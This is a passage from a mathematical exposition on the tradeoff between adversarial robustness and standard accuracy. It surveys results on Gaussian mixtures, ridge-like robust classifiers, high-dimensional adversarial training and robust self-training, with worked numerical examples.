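For balanced classes with μ = (1.5, 2, 4), Σ = 3I and ε = 1, the robust direction is (0.5, 1, 3), so the weight of the weakest feature relative to the strongest falls from 0.38 to 0.17. Accuracy and robustness conflict only slightly here, since the standard risk rises from 0.0032 to 0.0039 and the adversarial risk falls from 0.0355 to 0.0323.

It disappears only under strict conditions. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes and ℓ∞ attacks, the most robust classifier is also a Bayes classifier if and only if some number m ≥ ε satisfies

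$$\mu_i=m\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big((\Sigma^{-1}\mu)_i\big)\ \text{ where }(\Sigma^{-1}\mu)_i\neq0,\qquad |\mu_i|\le m\ \text{ elsewhere.}$$

For uncorrelated features, this means that every non-zero entry of μ has the same absolute value. Subtracting ε from each of these absolute values then rescales μ without changing its direction. Real data rarely have this symmetry, so some conflict between robustness and accuracy is almost certain in this model.

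The loss of accuracy is usually small, though. Turning away from the Bayes direction by a small angle raises the standard risk only in proportion to the square of the angle, and for weak attacks the angle is proportional to ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give explicit bounds of order ε². Write s² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so that the Bayes classifier's standard risk is Φ(−s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If ε is not too large, the most robust classifier's extra standard risk is at most

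$$\Phi\Big(-s+\frac{2C\varepsilon^2}{s}\Big)-\Phi(-s),\qquad C=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\frac{(h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)^2}{s^2},$$

where h contains the signs of the entries of Σ⁻¹μ. In the example, s is 2.72 and C is 0.157. The upper bound is then 0.0013 and the paper's lower bound is 0.0002, while the actual increase is 0.0007.

A robust classifier may not exist even when standard and robust risk do not conflict. Dan and colleagues compare two mixtures with d features of variance 1 under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 6/√d. In one, every feature has mean 6/√d. In the other, a single feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. The Bayes classifier has a standard risk of about one in a billion on both mixtures, and no classifier is more robust on either. But with 10,000 features, the attack raises the best classifier's error rate to 50% on the first mixture, while the error rate on the second stays below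 two in a billion.

### Unequal variances and ℓ2 attacks

For ℓ2 attacks, the worst shift z\* has length ε and points along w. Substituting this into the formula for w gives

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\lambda\,\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu\|=\varepsilon .$$

As in ridge regression, the attack acts like extra variance λ in every direction. Along each eigenvector of Σ with variance v, the Bayes classifier divides the component of μ by v, and the robust classifier divides it by v + λ. The two classifiers point in the same direction only if the ratio v/(v+λ) is the same for every nonzero component of μ, which requires those components to share one variance. With balanced classes, the conflict between robustness and accuracy therefore vanishes exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ.

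In an example with two features, the means are 1 and 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the features are equally informative, and the Bayes weights are 1 and 10. An attack with ε = 0.1 can cancel the small feature's mean. The robust weights are about 0.95 and 1.52. Compared with the Bayes weights, they lower the adversarial risk from 0.241 to 0.169 but raise the standard risk from 0.079 to 0.126, so the conflict between the two risks is not always negligible when the classes are balanced.

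The same condition appears in a recent theorem about transformers, the type of network used for language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that receives labelled examples of a task in its input and then classifies a new point without changing its parameters. The tasks are balanced Gaussian mixtures that differ only by a rotation. Even with unlimited tasks and examples, and enough layers, standard training gives the lowest possible adversarial risk only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, however many features there are. This condition is equivalent to r = 1, where r is the dimension of the space spanned by μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on, which equals the number of distinct variances among the components of μ.

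The agreement arises because standard training makes the transformer reproduce the direction Σ⁻¹μ, and adversarial training makes it reproduce (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. In one of Kumano's simulations, with 100 features and r = 10, switching from standard to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%.

### Three classes

With three classes, equal class sizes no longer prevent a conflict, even for equal variances and ℓ2 attacks. Suppose the means are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, each class has variance 1, and ε = 0.3. The Bayes classifier assigns the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 to the middle class. It has a standard risk of 0.411 and an adversarial risk of 0.561. A classifier that never outputs the middle class, and simply splits the line at zero, has a standard risk of 0.439 but an adversarial risk of only 0.495. (Dobriban and colleagues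 give 0.56 as the lowest adversarial risk in this case, but that is the figure for classifiers that keep the middle class.)

An interval narrower than 2ε is useless under attack, because the adversary can push every point out of it, and it still takes space from the outer classes. A robust classifier should therefore either never predict the middle class or give it an interval wider than 2ε. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the best thresholds jump as a result. In this example, the best interval's width jumps from zero to about 2.7 when the middle class's share rises past about 41%. Without an attack, the interval opens gradually once the share exceeds 23%.

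These results compare only classifiers that assign one interval to the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues conjectured that no other classifier does better, and proved it when the middle class is rare enough. They left the general case open in the 2022 version of their paper. The tradeoff doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the example contains a classifier more robust than the Bayes classifier.

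### Low-dimensional data

Images have thousands of pixels but far fewer independent ways of varying. One estimate that Javanmard and Mehrabi cite puts the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at about 35, out of 3,072 pixel values. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, they study data of the form x = Wz, where z follows an isotropic Gaussian mixture in k dimensions and the matrix W maps it into d dimensions. (They also allow a nonlinear function of each feature.) They proved that the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk approaches its standard risk if

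$$\frac{\varepsilon\,d^{1/2-1/p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\to0\qquad\text{as }d\to\infty,$$

for attacks in the ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector z. The conflict then disappears, because the most accurate classifier is also close to optimal under attack.

In the paper's main example, each of the d observed features has variance 1, and W stretches all k hidden directions equally, by a factor of √(d/k). An ℓ2 attack of radius ε on x therefore changes z by at most ε√(k/d), which is much smaller than ε when k is much smaller than d. For balanced classes with ‖μ‖ = 1, d = 300 and k = 3, an attack of radius 1 changes z by at most 0.1 and raises the risk from 0.159 to 0.184. With k = 300, the same attack raises the risk to 0.5.

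The conflict disappears because the signal grows while the attack stays the same size. Low dimension alone does not have this effect. Adding 297 features that are always zero to a data set with three features lowers k/d to 1/100 but leaves the signal and the frontier unchanged. If the attack in Javanmard and Mehrabi's example grew in proportion to √(d/k), the conflict would not shrink there either. For ℓ∞ attacks, their condition in this example reduces to ε√k → 0, which does not involve d.

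A classifier must also use the structure to close the gap between its standard and adversarial risks. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that the gap remains for a classifier that uses only one observed feature, however large d/k becomes.

### Do real classes overlap?

All these conflicts arise in distributions whose classes overlap. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that real image classes may not overlap. According to *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, they showed that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict when classes are well separated, and they found that images of different classes in several data sets were farther apart than the usual attack radii. If the classes themselves are more than 2ε apart, assigning each point to the nearest class gives zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk.

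This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about images from Gaussian formulas, but distances within a finite data set cannot settle it, because samples from overlapping Gaussian classes can also be far apart. With 3,072 features of variance 1, ‖μ‖ = 1 and 10,000 examples per class, the closest pair from opposite classes will almost certainly be more than 70 apart, compared with an attack radius of 0.5. Yet the classes overlap so much that even the Bayes classifier is wrong 16% of the time. If Yang and colleagues are nevertheless right about images, networks must lose accuracy in adversarial training because of the training method or the limited sample.

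## Adversarial training with limited data

Large models often have about as many parameters as training examples, or more. To describe them, theorists let the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together, with the sampling ratio κ = n/d fixed. Estimation error then does not vanish as n grows. In linear regression at κ = 2, for example, ordinary least squares has twice the standard risk of the true model, however large n and d are.

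### From a random matrix to five numbers

For ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training at radius ε_tr picks the model θ̂ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 .$$

This model has no closed formula and depends on all nd entries of the data matrix X, whose rows are the training inputs. But its two risks depend only on its length and its distance from θ₀. Javanmard and colleagues found the limits of this length and distance with the *Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem*, which replaces a problem containing a large random matrix with a much simpler one.

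They begin by isolating X. They treat the training errors as separate unknowns, tie them to θ by a constraint, and enforce the constraint with a vector v of multipliers. With b = θ − θ₀, this gives a minimisation over b and the training errors and a maximisation over v, in which X appears only in the product vᵀXb. The theorem then allows the replacement

$$v^\top Xb\;\longrightarrow\;\|b\|\,g^\top v+\|v\|\,h^\top b,$$

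where g and h are independent vectors of n and d standard normal numbers. An inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988 relates the two problems in one direction. If the problem is convex in b and concave in v, the relation also holds in the other direction, so for large n and d the two solutions have the same length ‖b‖.

In the new problem, one can work out the best direction of each vector for any given length. The remaining averages over g and h settle to constants as the dimension grows. That leaves a minimax problem in five scalars, which a computer solves quickly. One of the scalars is α, the limit of ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖/√d, and the others determine the length of θ̂. The standard risk is then σ² + α², and the formula from the unlimited-data case gives the adversarial risk. (Both risks and the noise variance σ² are divided by d here.)

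### Early gains and later losses

Javanmard and colleagues set σ = V = 1, where V = ‖θ₀‖/√d is the normalised size of the true model. For the algorithmic tradeoff curves, they set the test radius to 0.5 and ran gradient descent on problems with d = 1000. The simulated risks closely matched the theory. Solving the scalar equations at two training radii gives the following values.

| κ | Standard risk, ε_tr = 0 | Adversarial risk, ε_tr = 0 | Standard risk, ε_tr = 0.5 | Adversarial risk, ε_tr = 0.5 |
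|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.88 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

(For κ = 0.5, the columns for ε_tr = 0 describe the smallest model that fits every training label.)

At κ = 2, adversarial training lowers both the standard risk and the adversarial risk, so no tradeoff appears between radius 0 and radius 0.5. At κ = 10, it lowers the adversarial risk but raises the standard risk. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the algorithmic curve approaches the whole Pareto frontier as κ grows.

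The benefit at small κ comes from regularisation. The adversarial loss contains ‖θ‖, so it penalises large coefficients, much as ridge regression does. Near κ = 1, there is barely enough data to determine the least-squares solution, which fits the label noise with very large coefficients. A penalty prevents this. At κ = 2, ridge regression with the best penalty has a standard risk of 1.41, and adversarial training at radius 0.5 almost matches it. At κ = 10, the best penalty only lowers the risk from 1.11 to 1.10, and a strong penalty mostly shrinks coefficients that were already accurate.

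For κ > 1 and a small training radius, Javanmard and colleagues give the size of the gain:

$$\mathrm{SR}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\kappa-1}-2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\sigma^3\kappa^{3/2}}{(\kappa-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+V^2(\kappa-1)}}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}} .$$

With σ = V = 1, the standard risk initially falls by 3.2 per unit of training radius at κ = 2, but by only 0.2 at κ = 10. In the paper's curves for κ = 10, adversarial training begins to do harm at a radius of about 0.15. The authors checked these standard-risk curves against simulations averaged over 100 draws of the features and noise.

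When κ is below 1, the model has enough parameters to fit every label exactly, and training against a weak attack changes little. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that below some radius, adversarial training returns the smallest model that fits all the labels. A larger radius helps more. At κ = 0.5, raising the training radius from 0.5 to 1 lowers the standard risk from 2.40 to 1.90 and the adversarial risk from 4.20 to 2.92.

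Adversarial training also changes *double descent*, in which the standard risk of least squares rises to a peak and then falls again as the number of parameters per example increases. The peak is at κ = 1, where the model can just fit all the labels. Javanmard and colleagues found that the peak remains under adversarial training but moves towards more parameters per example as the training radius grows. The table shows this shift at radius 0.5, where the risk is higher at κ = 0.5 than at κ = 1. With the penalty, the model needs more parameters per example to fit the labels exactly. By the scalar equations, the trained model fits about 28% of them exactly at κ = 1 and 87% at κ = 0.5.

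### Classification and robust separability

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses the same theorem to calculate the accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers for the Gaussian mixture. The results depend on whether the training set is *robustly separable*, meaning that some linear classifier puts every training point on the correct side of its boundary and more than ε away from it, measured in the norm of the attack.

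Whether such a classifier exists depends on κ. Below a threshold κ\* the training set is almost certainly robustly separable, and above it almost certainly not. For ℓ2 attacks and features of variance 1, one can write their threshold as

$$\kappa_*=\max_{0\le m<1}\;\frac{1-m^2}{\mathbb E\big[(g+\varepsilon-m\|\mu\|)_+^2\big]},$$

where g is a standard normal variable, (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero, and m is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and μ. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the threshold is about 3.7 for ε = 0, 1.5 for ε = 0.5 and 0.72 for ε = 1. A stronger attack demands a wider margin, which is possible only with fewer examples per parameter.

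In the separable case, gradient descent can push the training loss to zero by scaling the classifier up, and its direction converges to that of a *maximum-margin classifier*, the smallest θ that satisfies

$$y_i\theta^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\ge1\quad\text{for every }i .$$

For ℓ2 attacks, this condition contains the same norm that the procedure minimises, so varying ε rescales the solution without changing its direction. Adversarial training therefore has no effect on standard accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, the condition contains the ℓ1 norm, so the direction changes with ε and standard accuracy falls.

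Above the threshold, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks raises standard accuracy. This is easiest to explain at large radii, where the penalty makes the coefficients so small that the loss is almost linear in θ. Minimizing the loss then gives a θ that points nearly in the direction of the average of yᵢxᵢ, which is the best estimate of the direction of μ if μ is equally likely to point any way. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and κ = 2, standard accuracy stays at about 72% up to a radius of 0.33, where the data stop being robustly separable. It then rises towards 79% as the radius approaches 1.22, compared with 84% for the Bayes classifier.

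With ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy above the threshold first rises and then falls, and the turning point depends on κ. The later decline is expected from the unlimited-data results, because the optimal direction against ℓ∞ attacks generally differs from the Bayes direction.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi tested these predictions in simulations with d = 400, drawing the entries of μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/d and averaging over 100 trials. The results closely matched the theory. Standard accuracy always fell as the number of parameters per example grew, so these experiments showed no double descent. The formulas cover one family of training methods, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi left open the question of the best possible tradeoff at a fixed κ.

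### How many examples robustness needs

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar answered a related question about all possible training methods. Let r be the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations, after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. They proved that even the best method has an adversarial risk above the lowest possible one by an amount of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\cdot\frac dn$$

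in the worst case, up to lower-order terms in the exponent, and they gave an efficient method that achieves this rate.

The attack therefore affects the rate only through r. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 3, the features have variance 1, and the ℓ2 attack has radius 1. The attack lowers r from 6 to 4, which multiplies the excess risk by about e^2.5 ≈ 12, so getting within a given distance of the best adversarial risk takes roughly 12 times as many examples as getting equally close to the best standard risk. But the attack also raises the unavoidable error by a factor of 17, from 0.13% to 2.3%, so the excess risk as a share of that error is no larger than it is without the attack.

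### A conflict caused only by the sample

In the regression model with label noise, robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies a case without this conflict, in which labels have no noise and the adversary may use only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged. The true model then has zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk. Yet adding correctly labelled, perturbed examples to a small training set can make the fitted model less accurate.

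For example, let the true model be (1, 0, 1), and let the three features have mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 0.01. The training set contains one input, (1, 0, 0), with label 1. The smallest model that fits it is (1, 0, 0). This model differs from the true one only in its third weight, and the third feature has variance 0.01, so the model's standard risk is 0.01. Suppose the adversary can add (−1, 1, 1) to any input. This never changes the true answer, but it changes the fitted model's output by 1, so the model's adversarial risk is about 1.

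Adversarial training adds the perturbed input (0, 1, 1), also with label 1. The smallest model that fits both examples is (1, ½, ½). The perturbation no longer affects its output, so its standard and robust risks are both 0.25, which is 25 times the previous standard risk. The risk rises because the new example requires the last two coefficients to add up to 1, and the smallest model splits this sum equally. This gives a coefficient of ½ to a feature that varies a lot and has no effect on the label. A third independent example would identify the true model and remove the problem.

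Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, *robust self-training*, uses unlabelled inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones. The engineer first trains a standard model on the labelled data and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. A second model must then fit the labelled examples and their perturbed copies while matching the first model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs as closely as possible. In the example, this gives weights of about (1, 0.01, 0.99) and a standard risk of 0.0001. The second feature varies much more than the third in the unlabelled inputs, so the second model puts far more weight on the third than on the second.

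In the noiseless setting, robust self-training never increases the standard risk. The second model is the projection of the first onto the set of models that fit all the labelled and perturbed examples, where distance is the average squared difference in predictions. This projection cannot increase the distance to any model in the set, and the set includes the true model as long as the labels are noiseless and the perturbations preserve the true answer. Raghunathan and colleagues also tried robust self-training with neural networks on CIFAR-10, where it improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training on the labelled images alone. For ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy was still below that of ordinary training.

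### Attacks that preserve the true answer

The usual adversarial risk keeps the original label after an attack, so it can count a correct answer as an error when the attack changes the true label. To separate these cases from the model's mistakes, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack *consistent* if it changes the trained classifier's answer without changing the true model's score θ₀ᵀx. This is stricter than requiring the true label to stay the same, since a score can change without changing sign. The error rate under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

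A consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to θ₀, so it can exploit only the part of the trained model θ̂ that is also perpendicular to θ₀. For ℓ2 attacks and noiseless labels, a consistent attack of radius ε therefore causes the same error as an unrestricted attack of radius ρε, where ρ is the sine of the angle between θ̂ and θ₀. As the cosine of this angle rises from 0.9 to 0.99, ρ falls from 0.44 to 0.14.

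More data brings θ̂ closer to the direction of θ₀, which lowers ρ. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the two error rates start from the same value at small κ, and that the error under consistent attacks falls faster as κ grows. Simulations with d = 500 agreed with their formulas. With unlimited data, a model that recovers the direction of θ₀ is not vulnerable to consistent attacks, and its remaining vulnerability comes entirely from perturbations that change the true score.

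At any finite κ, though, some vulnerability remains, because even the best possible estimator does not recover the exact direction of the true coefficients when they can take any value in a continuous range. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks an irreducible statistical phenomenon in this setting. More data or a better training method can reduce them but not eliminate them.

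### The path that training takes

The formulas of Javanmard and colleagues describe the model that minimises the training loss. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example or small batch, and often stop before reaching a minimum. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations for how the model changes throughout training when d is large and each example is used once. After k steps, the model has seen k examples, so k/d is both the training time and the sampling ratio.

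For regression, write q = ‖θ‖/√SR(θ) for the length of the current model relative to its typical error. On average, an adversarial training step at radius ε equals a step of ridge regression with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·εq and with the penalty

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon/q}{1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon q}.$$

With A = 1/q, this is the expression for γ that gave the most robust model with unlimited data, but q changes during training. At ε = 0.5, a model with q = 0.1 has a penalty of 4.1 and an almost unchanged learning rate. At q = 10, the penalty is 0.06 and the effective learning rate is five times the chosen rate. A model that starts with small coefficients is therefore heavily regularised at first, and the penalty weakens as its predictions improve.

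In ordinary noiseless regression, a small enough constant learning rate brings the model steadily closer to the true model. Sabelli proved that no constant learning rate guarantees the same steady progress toward the most robust model in adversarial training. The adversary causes errors even at the optimum, so updates on individual examples keep moving the model away from it.

If q settles to a limit, as it did in Sabelli's simulations, the model's average position converges to a ridge solution (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀, with λ given by the limiting q. Random fluctuations around that position add to the risk. As the learning rate goes to zero, the fluctuations vanish and the thresholds of Xing and colleagues reappear. At larger learning rates, both the fluctuations and the limiting penalty depend on the rate. Two training runs on the same data at the same radius can therefore produce different pairs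 of standard and adversarial risk if their learning rates or stopping times differ.
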